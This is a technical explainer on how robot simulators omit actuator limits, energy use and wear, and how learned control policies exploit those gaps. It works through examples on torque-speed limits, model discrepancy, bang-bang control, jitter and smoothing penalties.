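# Missing actuator limits, energy costs and wear in robot simulators, and how optimizers exploit them

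## What a robot simulator models and what it leaves out

A robot simulator is a program that computes how a robot's body moves in response to forces from its joints and the ground. Engineers use simulators to test controllers and, increasingly, to train them by trial and error, because training on the real robot is slow and a fall can break it. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) gave such reasons for training the controller of the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, in simulation before running it on the hardware.

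A simulator's physics engine computes the motion of the robot's body in some detail. It often models the actuator (the motor, electronics and gearing that move a joint) in much less detail. Many simulators treat the actuator as an ideal source of torque, or turning force, that delivers whatever the controller commands, up to a fixed limit, at any speed and for any length of time, without using energy or wearing out. Real actuators weaken as they turn faster, heat up, drain the battery and wear out, and their gears rattle. A controller trained in such a simulator can come to depend on strength that the real robot does not have.

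### From command to motion

Training runs as a loop around the policy, a learned function (usually a neural network) that maps sensor readings to commands. *Booster Lab* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a current version of this loop for the Booster T1, a humanoid robot. Fifty times a second, the policy takes in the last ten sets of readings, including joint angles, joint speeds and the direction of gravity. It outputs 21 numbers, one per controlled joint, and each number shifts that joint's target angle away from the standing pose.

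A target angle is not yet a torque. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller makes the conversion, and it behaves like a spring and a damper stretched between the joint and its target. Isaac Lab's *isaaclab.actuators*, the actuator reference for NVIDIA's robot-training framework, gives the formula, to which a user can also add a direct torque command:

τ = Kp (q_des − q) + Kd (v_des − v)

Here τ is the torque, q and v are the joint's current angle and speed, q_des and v_des are the desired ones, and the gains Kp and Kd set the stiffness of the spring and the strength of the damper. *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2023) uses a Kp of 50 N·m per radian, a Kd of 1 N·m·s per radian and a desired speed of zero for KAIST Hound, a 45 kg four-legged robot. A joint at rest half a radian from its target then gets 25 N·m.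 If it is already moving toward the target at 10 radians per second, it gets 15 N·m. The formula has no upper bound, so a joint at rest four radians from its target gets 200 N·m, even if its motor can't produce that much.

The physics engine puts this torque into the rigid-body equation, which is Newton's second law for a chain of stiff links:

M(q) a + c(q, v) = τ + J(q)ᵀ f

In this equation, inertia times acceleration, plus gravity and the forces that motion creates, equals the joint torques plus the effect of contact. M(q) is the mass matrix, which gives the inertia at each joint in the pose q, and a is the list of joint accelerations. The term c(q, v) combines gravity and effects such as the outward pull of a swinging leg. J(q)ᵀ f converts the contact forces f, for instance at the feet, into their effect on the joints. The engine solves for a, updates the speeds and angles over a short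 time step, and repeats. In Booster Lab, each step lasts 5 milliseconds, and the engine takes four steps for each policy decision.

The motor enters the equation only through τ and the inertia of its rotor, which engineers add to M. No term contains a voltage, a current or a temperature. The engine takes τ as an input and computes the resulting acceleration, whether τ is 20 N·m or 20,000 N·m. Other code has to check, before each step, whether a real actuator could produce that torque.

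After each decision, the program computes a reward, a score for what the robot just did. Tan and colleagues rewarded the Minitaur for the distance it covered in the desired direction and subtracted a small penalty for energy use. Chen and colleagues rewarded the T1 for matching a commanded velocity and subtracted penalties for torque, energy, joint speed, abrupt changes of command and many other quantities. The rewards add up over an episode, which is one attempt at the task and lasts at most 20 seconds, or 1,000 decisions, on the T1. A reset then returns the simulated robot to a starting state, and no heat or wear carries over from the previous attempt. Isaac Lab runs 4,096 copies of the T1 in parallel, and a learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward.

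### Two numbers per joint

Simulators usually apply one check between the PD controller and the rigid-body equation. They clip the torque, replacing any value outside a limit with the nearest allowed value. The limit commonly comes from the robot's description file. In the widely used Unified Robot Description Format (URDF), each joint has one effort limit and one velocity limit. A user's post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *UDRF Import Velocity and Effort Limits*, shows an entry for an elbow with an effort limit of 66.18 N·m and a velocity limit of 1.521 radians per second.

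If a simulator limits a motor only by a constant maximum torque and a constant maximum speed, the allowed combinations form a rectangle on a plot of torque against speed. Shin and colleagues point out that a real motor's operating region is more like a trapezoid, because the available torque falls as speed rises. The simulator therefore permits full torque at full speed, which the real motor can't deliver.

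How far a simulated motor can exceed the real one depends on which torque and speed limits the engineer chooses. Chen and colleagues measured the torque-speed curves of the T1's actuators and set the limits at the knee of each curve, where torque starts to drop. For the robot's knee joint, this gave 60 N·m and 12.57 radians per second. The rectangle formed by these limits stays within what the motor did on the test bench, and if anything it excludes some higher speeds the motor can reach under light load. Using the motor's peak torque and unloaded top speed, both listed on an ordinary datasheet, would instead allow combinations of high torque and high speed that the motor can't produce.

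Sometimes a simulated actuator has a torque limit but no effective speed limit. mjlab's *Actuators*, the guide to actuators in a training framework built on the physics engine MuJoCo, uses a hip motor of the Unitree G1 humanoid as an example. The example records a torque limit of 88 N·m and a speed limit of 32 radians per second, but passes only the torque limit to the simulated actuator. The actuator's settings therefore allow the joint to apply 88 N·m at any speed. In Isaac Lab, the setting velocity_limit has no effect when the physics engine runs the PD controller, for compatibility with older versions. A user who wants a speed limit has to set velocity_limit_sim instead.

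### What is often absent

Even a well-chosen rectangle has no room for the following:

- Torque that falls with speed: a turning motor generates a voltage against its own supply (the back-EMF), so the faster it turns, the less torque it has left.
- Supply limits: the motors usually share one battery, whose voltage sags when they draw heavy current together and drops further as the charge runs down.
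- Heat: current warms the motor's windings, and a hot actuator has to reduce its torque or risk burning out.
- Free play and friction: gear teeth leave a small gap that the motor must cross before the joint moves, and friction takes a share of the torque.
- Fatigue and wear: every hard step or sudden reversal uses up a little of the life of the gears and other moving parts.

A simulator has a missing limit when its equations leave out a physical constraint, energy use or a hardware state such as wear.

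### What current simulators offer

Engineers can simulate most of these things, often with stock components. Google DeepMind's *MuJoCo DC Motor Model* documents a motor component named dcmotor, which computes torque from voltage, speed and electrical resistance. MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026) lists it as added in version 3.7.0, on April 14, 2026. The table lists the ready-made options in the 2026 documentation of three widely used tools.

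| | Isaac Lab | Google DeepMind's MuJoCo | mjlab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque that falls with speed | DC-motor class | dcmotor | its own DC-motor class, or MuJoCo's dcmotor |
| Supply limits | no actuator class | fixed voltage ceiling | fixed voltage ceiling; battery sag through an add-on |
| Heat | no actuator class | winding temperature, which raises resistance | same as MuJoCo |
| Free play | no actuator class | two joints in series | through the MuJoCo robot model |
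| Friction | static, dynamic and viscous | the same kinds, plus a detailed stick-slip model | same as MuJoCo |
| Fatigue and wear | none | none | none |

Isaac Lab's DC-motor class keeps the PD formula but replaces the constant torque limit with one that falls to zero at the motor's unloaded top speed. Other classes delay the command, vary the torque limit with the joint's angle, or replace the whole calculation with a neural network trained on recordings of a real actuator. NVIDIA's *Isaac Sim Core (Actuators)* describes a separate, experimental extension for actuators in the Newton physics engine. The extension passes each command through an optional delay, then a controller, then a clamp that represents the motor's limits.

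BAM, a package of actuator models, includes a battery add-on for mjlab. According to BAM's *mjlab (MuJoCo GPU)*, the add-on sums the current of all joints in a group and lowers the supply voltage accordingly. Joints in different groups do not affect each other, so the simulation underestimates the voltage drop if the user splits joints that share a battery into separate groups.

A feature listed in the table may still be modeled incompletely. MuJoCo's dcmotor tracks the temperature of the windings, and a warmer winding has more resistance and so draws less current from a given voltage. But Google DeepMind says the component does not model thermal derating, which is the cut in allowed current as a motor nears its maximum temperature. A simulated motor can therefore run past the point where a real one would have its current reduced.

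Which actuator effects people switch on matters more than which ones a simulator offers. mjlab's guide describes plain PD control with a single torque limit as "the most common starting point". Chen and colleagues measured whole torque-speed curves and trained in a framework that offers a torque limit that falls with speed, but they still reduced each curve to two constants. There are good reasons to simplify, since each extra effect adds parameters that someone has to find and can also reduce numerical stability. According to mjlab, torque laws computed outside the physics engine, including its own DC-motor class, are less robust at large time steps or high gains. MuJoCo's dcmotor largely avoids this problem because it runs inside the engine, but it is only a few months old.

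### What it means to exploit a simulator

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and on the real machine. Tan and colleagues, who call it the reality gap, name unmodeled dynamics, wrong parameters and numerical errors among its causes. Missing actuator limits are a kind of unmodeled dynamics.

Tan and colleagues first modeled the Minitaur robot's motors as ideal ones, whose torque grows in proportion to current. Real torque levels off at high current, so under a controller that worked fine in simulation, the real robot often sank to its feet or could not lift them. They replaced the linear model with a curve that flattens at high current.

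Any controller can run into a discrepancy like that, but optimization makes it worse because a learning algorithm tries enormous numbers of variations and keeps whatever raises the reward. Suppose two ways of running would work equally well on the real robot, but one would work better if the motors had more torque at high speed. In a simulator that allows the extra torque, that one scores higher, and training moves toward it. Exploiting a simulator, in this sense, means gaining reward from behavior that the simulator permits and the real machine does not. The policy needs neither intent nor information about where the simulator is wrong. The reward doesn't distinguish impossible torque from torque the real motors can produce, so the search drifts toward states where the simulator permits more than the real robot can do.

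Shin and colleagues trained a running policy for the KAIST Hound robot without modeling the motor's true torque-speed region. When they ran the policy in simulation up to high speed, its commands left that region. They then evaluated the same policy with the limit switched on, clipping every infeasible torque to what the motor could deliver. With the limit on, the average reward over three seconds of steady running was lower at speeds of 4 m/s and above. The reward function already included penalties for joint torque and joint speed, so mild penalties on effort were evidently not enough to keep the policy inside the region. Both evaluations took place in simulation, so the comparison isolates the effect of this limit but does not measure how much speed the real robot would have lost.

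There was no drop below 3 m/s, because the policy's torque commands lay inside the region. A simulator can omit a limit without harm as long as no task pushes the robot to that limit.

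## Why a missing limit is not a numerical error

A simulator solves its equations of motion approximately, one short time step at a time, and each step can add a small error. Numerical error is the difference between the simulator's output and the exact solution of those equations. Engineers have good methods for finding and reducing it, but these methods don't find a missing actuator limit, because that fault is in the equations themselves and would remain even if the program solved them exactly.

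### Verification and validation

Computational science calls these two checks verification and validation. *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2002) reviews how engineers test simulations of fluid flow. It defines verification as assessing a solution's accuracy by comparing it with known solutions, and validation as assessing a simulation's accuracy by comparing it with experimental data. Verification checks whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks whether they are the right equations. The review credits Patrick Roache, who wrote a book on verification, with observing that verification is a matter of mathematics, not physics. The equations being solved need not have any relationship to the real world.

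They list five main sources of error for verification to look for:

- a grid that is too coarse in space
- time steps that are too long
- an iterative calculation that stops too early
- the computer's rounding of numbers
- programming mistakes

An engineer could remove all five from a robot simulator with ideal motors, and the motors would still be ideal.

### A joint spinning up

For example, a joint might have an inertia of 0.1 kg·m² and a motor with a stall torque (the torque at zero speed) of 20 N·m and a no-load speed (the speed at which its torque falls to zero) of 20 radians per second. If the controller commands full torque from rest, how long does the joint take to reach 18 radians per second?

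If the simulator applies a constant 20 N·m, the joint accelerates at 20/0.1 = 200 radians per second squared and reaches 18 radians per second in 18/200 = 0.090 seconds.

In a simple model of a real motor, back-EMF makes the available torque fall in a straight line from 20 N·m at rest to zero at 20 radians per second. With ω for the joint's speed, the equation becomes:

0.1 dω/dt = 20 − ω

Its solution is ω = 20(1 − e^(−10t)), which reaches 18 when t = ln(10)/10 = 0.230 seconds. The joint needs 2.6 times as long as the constant-torque model predicts.

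A simulator would calculate both times numerically. The simplest method, forward Euler, works out the acceleration at the start of each time step and holds it constant until the next. It gives these times, with interpolation between steps:

| Time step | Constant torque | Torque that falls with speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 0.0900 s | 0.2185 s |
| 5 ms | 0.0900 s | 0.2245 s |
| 1 ms | 0.0900 s | 0.2291 s |
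| 0.1 ms | 0.0900 s | 0.2301 s |
| Exact solution | 0.0900 s | 0.2303 s |

In the right-hand column, the numerical error with a 1 ms time step is about a thousandth of a second, or 0.5%. Reducing the time step tenfold reduces the error about tenfold. This is called convergence under refinement, and engineers rely on it to estimate the remaining numerical error.

The constant-torque column has no numerical error at any of these time steps, because Euler's method is exact when acceleration is constant. By the standards of verification, it is the better of the two simulations, but it is still wrong by a factor of 2.6, and a smaller time step would not reduce that error.

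### Model discrepancy

An engineer who finds that the real joint takes 0.230 seconds to reach 18 radians per second might try to match that time by lowering the simulator's constant torque to 7.8 N·m. But the simulated joint then takes 0.128 seconds to reach 10 radians per second, while the real one takes 0.069. The simulated joint also reaches 25 radians per second after 0.32 seconds, a speed the real motor can't reach. No constant torque can match the real joint at every speed.

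Statisticians have a term for the error that remains after the best possible fit. Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), called it model inadequacy, and many later authors call it model discrepancy. *Calibration and Sensitivity*, a chapter of an online textbook, writes their idea as an equation:

y_R(x) = y_M(x, u*) + b(x)

Here y_R is the real system's behavior under conditions x, and y_M is the model's output under the same conditions with its parameters at their best values, u*. The discrepancy b(x) is the systematic difference that remains. For the joint, x could be the target speed, y the time to reach it, and u* the best constant torque. The real torque changes with speed, and even the best constant can't reproduce that change. Drawing the constant at random during training doesn't reproduce it either, because each draw is still a constant.

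*Model Validation and Prediction*, a chapter of a National Academies study on assessing simulations, illustrates model discrepancy with balls dropped from a tower. A model with only gravity is not good enough for balls of different sizes and densities, so it needs a term for air drag. Without that term, a ball in the model gains speed as long as it falls, just as the joint with constant torque gains speed as long as the motor pushes.

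The National Academies give the example of predicting a drop from 100 m when the test tower is only 60 m high. They use it to show that agreement with experiments supports a model only under conditions near those tested. They conclude that calling a model "validated" is unjustified unless the claim specifies the quantity, the accuracy and the range of conditions.

Actuator models need that caution. The two versions of the joint differ by only about 5% in the time they take to reach 2 radians per second (0.0100 against 0.0105 seconds), so the constant-torque model could easily pass a validation test at low speed. An optimizer rewarded for speed then drives the joint beyond the speeds anyone tested.

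### Direction, solvers and detection

Numerical error can be in either direction. Forward Euler at 1 ms makes the joint slightly too fast, at 0.2291 seconds, while backward Euler, which uses the acceleration at the end of each step, makes it slightly too slow, at 0.2314 seconds.

Removing an upper limit on motor torque either raises the best achievable score in simulation or leaves it unchanged. The policy can still choose every torque the real motor can produce, plus some it can't, so its best option can't get worse. A particular policy might still overshoot and fall when it gets more torque, and training doesn't always find the best policy.

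Changing the solver doesn't help either. A more accurate method, such as fourth-order Runge-Kutta, gives 0.2303 seconds for the motor whose torque falls with speed and still gives 0.0900 seconds for the ideal one. A different physics engine gives the same two results with the same two motor models.

A second simulator exposes the problem if it contains the limit. In *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained running policies for BlackPanther2, a 36.5 kg four-legged robot, in the simulator Isaac Gym, then tested them in MuJoCo under realistic actuator limits. A policy trained with a detailed torque-speed envelope (the set of torque and speed pairs the motor can deliver) reached 12.4 m/s. A policy trained with a simple rectangular envelope reached 11.0 m/s and kept the body less steady, with the sum of squared pitch and roll rates over the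 run 21% higher.

Tao and colleagues explain that the second policy had exploited torque that the motors could not deliver, so clipping left it short of power near top speed. They report one figure per method, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The gap appeared in MuJoCo because they had given it realistic limits. If they had copied the rectangle into MuJoCo too, the policy could still have used torque that the motors could not deliver.

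Energy and momentum both balance, so the usual physical checks don't reveal the problem either. The constant-torque joint turns 0.81 radians in 0.090 seconds, so the motor does 20 × 0.81 = 16.2 joules of work. The joint's kinetic energy at the end is ½ × 0.1 × 18² = 16.2 joules. Torque multiplied by time is 1.8 N·m·s, which equals the angular momentum the joint has gained.

Those checks are still useful for finding numerical errors. An optimizer could also exploit a coarse contact calculation that added a little energy at every footstep, but the energy balance would show the error and a smaller time step would usually shrink it.

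A power calculation does show that the ideal motor is unrealistic. At 18 radians per second, it delivers 20 × 18 = 360 watts. The motor whose torque falls with speed never delivers more than 100 watts, which it reaches at half its no-load speed. But someone has to supply the 100-watt limit from a datasheet or a test bench.

### Omissions that make the simulator too strict

The argument about direction applies to missing upper limits, but not to every omission in a simulator. When a motor brakes a moving joint, the back-EMF adds to the supply voltage. Extending the same straight torque-speed line gives 38 N·m of braking torque at 18 radians per second. If the electronics can handle the current, the joint stops in ln(38/20)/10 = 0.064 seconds. A simulator that caps torque at 20 N·m in both directions predicts 0.090 seconds. Because it underestimates the robot's braking ability, a policy trained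 in it may never learn to brake as hard as the hardware allows.

Tan and colleagues may have started with a simulated actuator that was too restrictive. Before they improved their simulator, training produced only a slow walk for the Minitaur. They suspected that the default motor model in the physics engine Bullet damped motion too much. After they added a better actuator model and realistic delays, training produced a gallop that reached 1.34 m/s in simulation and 1.18 m/s on the robot.

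Despite its excess damping, the original simulator was still not safe to train in. The real Minitaur fell over immediately when it ran the slow walk. A simulator can make control harder than it really is in some ways and easier in others, and the default version also lacked any delay between sensing and acting.

### Treating the missing torque as a disturbance

Engineers often design a controller to tolerate any disturbance up to a fixed size. In the spin-up example, the ideal motor supplies 20 N·m and the real one supplies 20 − ω N·m at a speed of ω radians per second, so the shortfall is ω N·m. A controller that tolerates any disturbance up to 18 N·m therefore tolerates the shortfall at speeds up to 18 radians per second, even though the motor model is still wrong.

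With this protection, the controller can count on only 2 N·m at every speed, so the guaranteed time to reach 18 radians per second becomes 0.9 seconds, about four times as long as the real motor takes. A bound that grows with speed would be less conservative, but it would put the torque-speed line back into the model as a disturbance bound. Both approaches require knowing how large the missing term is, and a safety proof that assumes a smaller disturbance doesn't cover the real motor.

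Robustness training without such a bound may not be enough. Tan and colleagues trained 100 Minitaur controllers in the default simulator, 100 in the same simulator with random pushes, and 100 in the improved simulator with the same pushes. The pushes were 130 to 220 newtons, lasted 0.06 seconds and came every 1.2 seconds. The researchers ran the best three controllers from each group on the robot, three times each.

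All the selected controllers did well in simulation. On the robot, both groups from the default simulator, with and without random pushes, performed poorly, while the group from the improved simulator performed about as well as it had in simulation. General robustness did not make up for the default simulator's faults. The experiment doesn't rule out that a large enough bound could cover an omission, because random pushes on the body are not a worst-case bound on joint torque, and the improved simulator added delays as well as a better motor model.

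### When the two kinds of error mix

The time step can influence which physics an engineer includes. For example, current takes time to build up in a motor's windings. If the time constant is 1 ms and the physics engine takes 5 ms steps, forward Euler multiplies any error in the current by −4 at each step, and the simulation diverges.

One solution is to delete the equation for the current and let torque follow the command instantly. Another is to use backward Euler, which stays stable but makes the current rise too slowly, so that it reaches 83% of its final value after one step instead of 99%. Deleting the equation is an omission and the backward Euler result is a numerical error, but both result from the coarse time step. A smaller step fixes the numerical error, but the omission remains until someone restores the equation.

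Some statisticians draw the line between numerical error and model discrepancy differently. Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming count choices about how to implement the science as a source of model discrepancy, along with simplified science and features that nobody knew to include. Bullet's default motor shows why that can be reasonable, because its mismatch with a real motor comes partly from the solver and partly from a wrong description of the actuator. According to Tan and colleagues, it chooses a torque so that the joint meets its target condition at the end of the time step, whereas a real controller reacts to the current angle and speed. At high gains, the simulated motor can stay steady while the real one oscillates.

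Errors can also cancel. Engineers sometimes add damping to a joint to keep a simulation stable. Adding 1 N·m·s/rad of damping to the constant-torque joint makes the net torque at full command 20 − ω, which is the real motor's torque-speed line, so the spin-up takes the correct 0.230 seconds.

But suppose the controller commands only 5 N·m at 10 radians per second. The real motor's limit at that speed is 10 N·m, so it can deliver the torque, and the joint speeds up. In the simulator, the damping subtracts 10 N·m, and the joint slows down. The National Academies' *Overview and Study Charter*, the opening chapter of their study, warns of this difficulty, noting that numerical approximations can make it hard to tell whether a program gets the "right answer for the right reason".

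Oberkampf and Trucano give a similar warning about canceling errors and treat verification as the first step of validation. For an actuator model, that means reducing the time step until the answer stops changing, and only then comparing the simulated motor with a real one at the speeds and torques the task requires.

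## How free effort produces bang-bang and jittery control

An ideal simulated motor uses no energy, even at full torque. Unless the reward penalizes effort, a policy scores no higher for doing the same task equally well with less torque. The resulting policies often use bang-bang control, which switches between the extreme allowed commands and uses almost nothing in between. Many also jitter, making rapid small changes of command that serve no purpose in the task.

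### Why the best command is an extreme one

The usual explanation of bang-bang control is Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from optimal control theory. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, applied it to robot learning. They consider a system whose state s changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)a, where the command a lies between −1 and 1. The controller earns reward at the rate r(s) and pays an effort cost c(a). According to the principle, the best command at each moment maximizes a quantity called the Hamiltonian:

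H = r(s) − c(a) + p · (f(s) + g(s)a)

Here p is a list of prices, one for each state variable, and each price is the future reward gained from a small increase in that variable. Only two terms contain the command, so the controller has to maximize σa − c(a), where σ = p · g(s) is the benefit per unit of command. The best command depends on the cost:

- If effort is free, σa is a straight line, and its highest point is at one end of the range. The best command is 1 when σ is positive and −1 when σ is negative.
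- If the cost is |a|, the best command is 0 while σ lies between −1 and 1, and an extreme otherwise. Control theorists call this bang-off-bang control.
- If the cost is a², the expression σa − a² is a curve that peaks at a = σ/2. Intermediate commands become optimal, and the command reaches its limit only when σ is beyond 2 or −2.

Robots fit this description because joint acceleration in the rigid-body equation is linear in torque, at least while ground contacts stay the same.

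A quadratic cost restores intermediate commands only if it is large enough. With a cost of 0.1a², the peak moves to a = 5σ, so full command is optimal again for any σ above 0.2. A penalty on mechanical power alone doesn't restore intermediate torques, because mechanical power is torque times speed, which is linear in torque.

### Moving one kilogram by one metre

For example, a controller must move a 1 kg mass 1 m, from rest to rest, with a force of at most 1 N. Here σ changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once and the fastest move switches once. The controller pushes forward with 1 N for one second, then brakes with 1 N for another. The squared force, integrated over the 2 seconds, is 2 N²·s.

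If the controller has 3 seconds and minimizes squared force, the best command is proportional to σ, so the force falls linearly from 0.67 N at the start to −0.67 N at the end. The integral of squared force over a move lasting T seconds is 12/T³, or 0.44 N²·s for this move, which is 78% less than for the fastest move.

| Move | Duration | Peak force | Summed force | Summed squared force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
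| Bang-bang | 2 s | 1 N | 2.00 N·s | 2.00 N²·s |
| Bang-off-bang | 3 s | 1 N | 0.76 N·s | 0.76 N²·s |
| Straight-line force | 3 s | 0.67 N | 1.00 N·s | 0.44 N²·s |

The first increases in the move's duration give most of the saving. A 2.45-second move, the shortest that keeps the straight-line force within 1 N, needs 59% less squared force than the fastest move.

The fastest move also depends most on the force limit being right. If the real actuator can deliver only 0.7 N and the controller replays the bang-bang commands, the mass stops after 0.7 m. The 3-second move, in which force changes linearly with time, still reaches the target because it never needs more than 0.67 N.

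*Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar difference in effort for a simulated humanoid arm that followed every command perfectly, however much torque that took. A learned policy used 98 joules per successful reach, and a planner that moved the arm along a smooth path used 22. The planner had an advantage because it received the target joint angles, while the policy received only the hand's target position and orientation. Still, 88% of the policy's energy went into heating the motor windings, a loss that grows with the square of the current.

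### Policies that use only the extremes

Seyde and colleagues tested how much simulated robots need intermediate commands. Most policies are Gaussian: the network outputs the center of a bell curve for each joint, and the program draws a command from that curve. They replaced the bell curve with a weighted coin flip between the lowest and highest command. They then trained both types of policy with four learning algorithms on tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated benchmarks that includes a running cheetah, a walking dog and a walking humanoid.

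In the published learning curves, the coin-flip policies generally scored about as well as the Gaussian ones, except with particular pairs of algorithm and task and on tasks that penalize effort. In one of these tasks, a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it. The coin-flip policies did both, but they kept incurring the penalty for full force while balancing because they couldn't apply a small force.

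The Gaussian policies could output any command, but on several tasks they also output mostly extreme ones. On the cart task, which penalizes effort, their commands were extreme during the swing-up and near zero during balancing, as the theory suggests.

Seyde and colleagues then added two penalties to a walking and a running task, one on the size of each command and one on the change between commands. Both made the commands less extreme. But the new gaits coped only slightly better with sensor noise, delays and a slower control rate, and the running robot scored lower on the original reward. None of those disturbances weakened the motors, so the experiment doesn't test whether a penalty helps when the real motor is weaker than the simulated one, though it does help in the one-metre example.

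Penalties can also stop a policy from learning. When rewards were rare, the Gaussian policies reduced their effort penalty by barely moving, and never found the reward. *World Models as Reference Trajectories for Rapid Motor Adaptation* (2025) describes the same problem with a plain quadratic penalty and avoids it by penalizing only commands above a threshold.

### How much comes from the learning algorithm

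Free effort seems to be only part of the explanation. In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated skeleton with 80 leg muscles to walk, using PPO, the most common algorithm for training walking robots. The policy put 89% of its muscle commands within 5% of a limit. When they replaced the bell curve from which the policy sampled its commands with a distribution that can't produce values outside the allowed range, the share fell to 15% and the average reward was slightly higher, so the task evidently didn't require extreme commands.

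They traced much of the effect to PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards random commands so that the policy keeps exploring. Many programs calculate this bonus before they squeeze the command into its allowed range. The bonus then always favors a wider bell curve of commands but doesn't stop the curve's center from drifting past the limit. In a second set of runs, 71% of commands were near a limit with the usual bonus, 30% with no bonus, and 19% when the program calculated the bonus after squeezing the command. The version with the most commands near a limit earned the lowest reward.

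In a separate task, where a simulated dog had to stand up, He and colleagues found that directly penalizing the center of the bell curve cut the share of near-limit commands from 24% to 2.5% or less, with no loss of reward.

Other experiments also show that the algorithm strongly affects how often commands come near the limit. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two algorithms on the same humanoid maze task. One produced commands beyond 95% of the limit 0.7% of the time, and the other 92% of the time.

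*Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (Shamass, 2026) studies a problem close to the one-metre example, in which a frictionless cart must reach a target as fast as possible. In theory, only extreme commands are optimal here. The learning algorithm SAC took 31.6 steps on average, compared with 30.3 for a bang-bang reference controller, but only 32% of its commands reached 90% of the limit. Shamass then altered the algorithm to push commands toward the limits. That put 99% of commands there, but the cart reached the target from only 2% of the starting points because the policy no longer switched direction at the right time.

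These results are compatible with Pontryagin's principle, because the principle describes the optimal controller and training may find a different one. When effort is free, policies that use very different amounts of effort can receive almost the same reward, so details of the algorithm can determine which one training finds.

A policy can also produce extreme torque even when its commands stay inside the limits of their range. In *Getting SAC to Work on a Massive Parallel Simulator* (2025), Antonin Raffin relays researcher Nico Bohlinger's explanation for why walking policies often command joint angles that the joint can't reach. The PD controller turns a distant target into a large torque, so the policy gets the torque it needs whatever the gains are. An engineer looking for bang-bang control therefore has to check the torques as well as the commands.

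### Where jitter comes from

The fastest one-metre move is pure bang-bang control, but it switches only once and has no jitter. Jitter can occur far from any limit. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) shows a flight controller whose commands kept switching back and forth while its output stayed well inside the allowed range.

Jitter may barely affect a task reward. Suppose a controller running at 50 Hz holds the 1 kg mass at its target by alternating between 1 N and −1 N. The mass moves back and forth by 0.1 mm, so a reward for staying at the target hardly changes. But the squared force accumulates at 1 N²·s per second, so two seconds of holding the mass this way take as much effort as the whole fast move. Pontryagin's principle doesn't rule this out when effort is free, because σ is zero at the target and every command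 is equally good.

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) describes a drone that may alternate between full and minimum thrust while flying straight through a narrow gate. The paper's remedy is to let the controller choose the midpoint of the range as well as the two ends.

Policies also jitter when they react too strongly to small changes in their input. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues demonstrated this in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), using a simple task in which each command moves the controller directly toward a goal. The perfect command equals the remaining distance, but standard algorithms learned to take large steps in one direction or the other, so the controller kept overshooting. If each step is 1.9 times the remaining distance, for example, the controller lands past the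 goal with 90% of its error left, and it still has 35% after ten steps.

On a real robot, such a policy constantly reacts to small changes caused by sensor noise, and free play in the gears can add oscillations. High gains in the PD controller amplify the resulting jitter. With a Kp of 50 N·m per radian, the value Shin and colleagues used for KAIST Hound, a wobble of 0.02 radians in the target angle changes the torque by 1 N·m.

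Exploration noise is another source. During training, the program draws each command at random from the bell curve, and engineers usually remove this randomness when they deploy the policy. Experiments by He and colleagues showed that a policy can come to rely on the noise. A walking policy they trained with the usual entropy bonus earned an average reward of 13,829 with the noise and only 899 without it.

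### Penalizing changes of command

A simple remedy is an action-rate penalty, which reduces the reward by a weight w times the squared change between consecutive commands. The fast one-metre move loses 4w for its single reversal, whereas the controller that alternates between 1 N and −1 N while holding still loses 4w fifty times a second. The penalty can therefore suppress jitter but barely affect bang-bang control.

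An effort penalty on squared force does little to discourage small jitter around a large command, because a force that alternates between 0.45 and 0.55 N has a mean square only 1% higher than a steady 0.5 N.

Penalizing commands beyond a limit can also smooth control. According to *Generalizing deep reinforcement learning across cable-driven parallel robot configurations with actuator-level policies* (2026), a policy for a cable-driven robot was too noisy for real hardware until its reward included a penalty on commands beyond the motors' current limits. Too large a penalty made its tracking slightly worse.

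Researchers disagree about how well reward penalties work. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026) say in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* that the penalties depend heavily on the other reward terms and rarely smooth a policy enough. But *Athena-WBC* (2026), which trains humanoids to follow recorded motions, found them effective against jitter. The penalties reduced its measure of command activity between 8 and 25 Hz from 0.063 without smoothing to 0.009, but they could limit how closely the robot followed the motion.

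### Smoothing the policy directly

Mysore and colleagues bypassed the reward. Their method, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), subtracts two terms from the objective that the algorithm uses to update the policy. With π(s) for the policy's command in state s, the terms are:

L_T = ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖

L_S = ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄)‖

The temporal term L_T measures how much the command changes from one step to the next. The spatial term L_S measures how much the command changes when the program adds random noise to the state, producing s̄. Each term has its own weight.

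The CAPS experiments used a real quadrotor drone whose controller had to match the rotation rates requested by a pilot. They compared CAPS in flight with a conventional PID controller and the best policy from Neuroflight, an earlier project whose reward contained many hand-tuned terms meant to produce smooth control.

| Controller | Tracking error | Average current |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional PID | 5.01 deg/s | 8.07 A |
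| Neuroflight | 5.19 deg/s | 22.87 A |
| PPO with temporal term only | 7.82 deg/s | 7.59 A |
| PPO with spatial term only | 14.85 deg/s | 4.59 A |
| PPO with CAPS (both terms) | 9.28 deg/s | 4.86 A |

CAPS drew 79% less current than Neuroflight, but its tracking error was 79% larger. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of CAPS, because the two policies trained on different rewards and the CAPS figures are averages over ten policies. The PID controller is a more useful comparison for judging how much current Neuroflight wasted. It tracked slightly better than Neuroflight with about a third of the current, so most of Neuroflight's current did not improve its tracking.

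Mysore and colleagues also say that Neuroflight's oscillating commands could overheat the motors and that CAPS significantly reduced heating and wear, but they give no temperatures.

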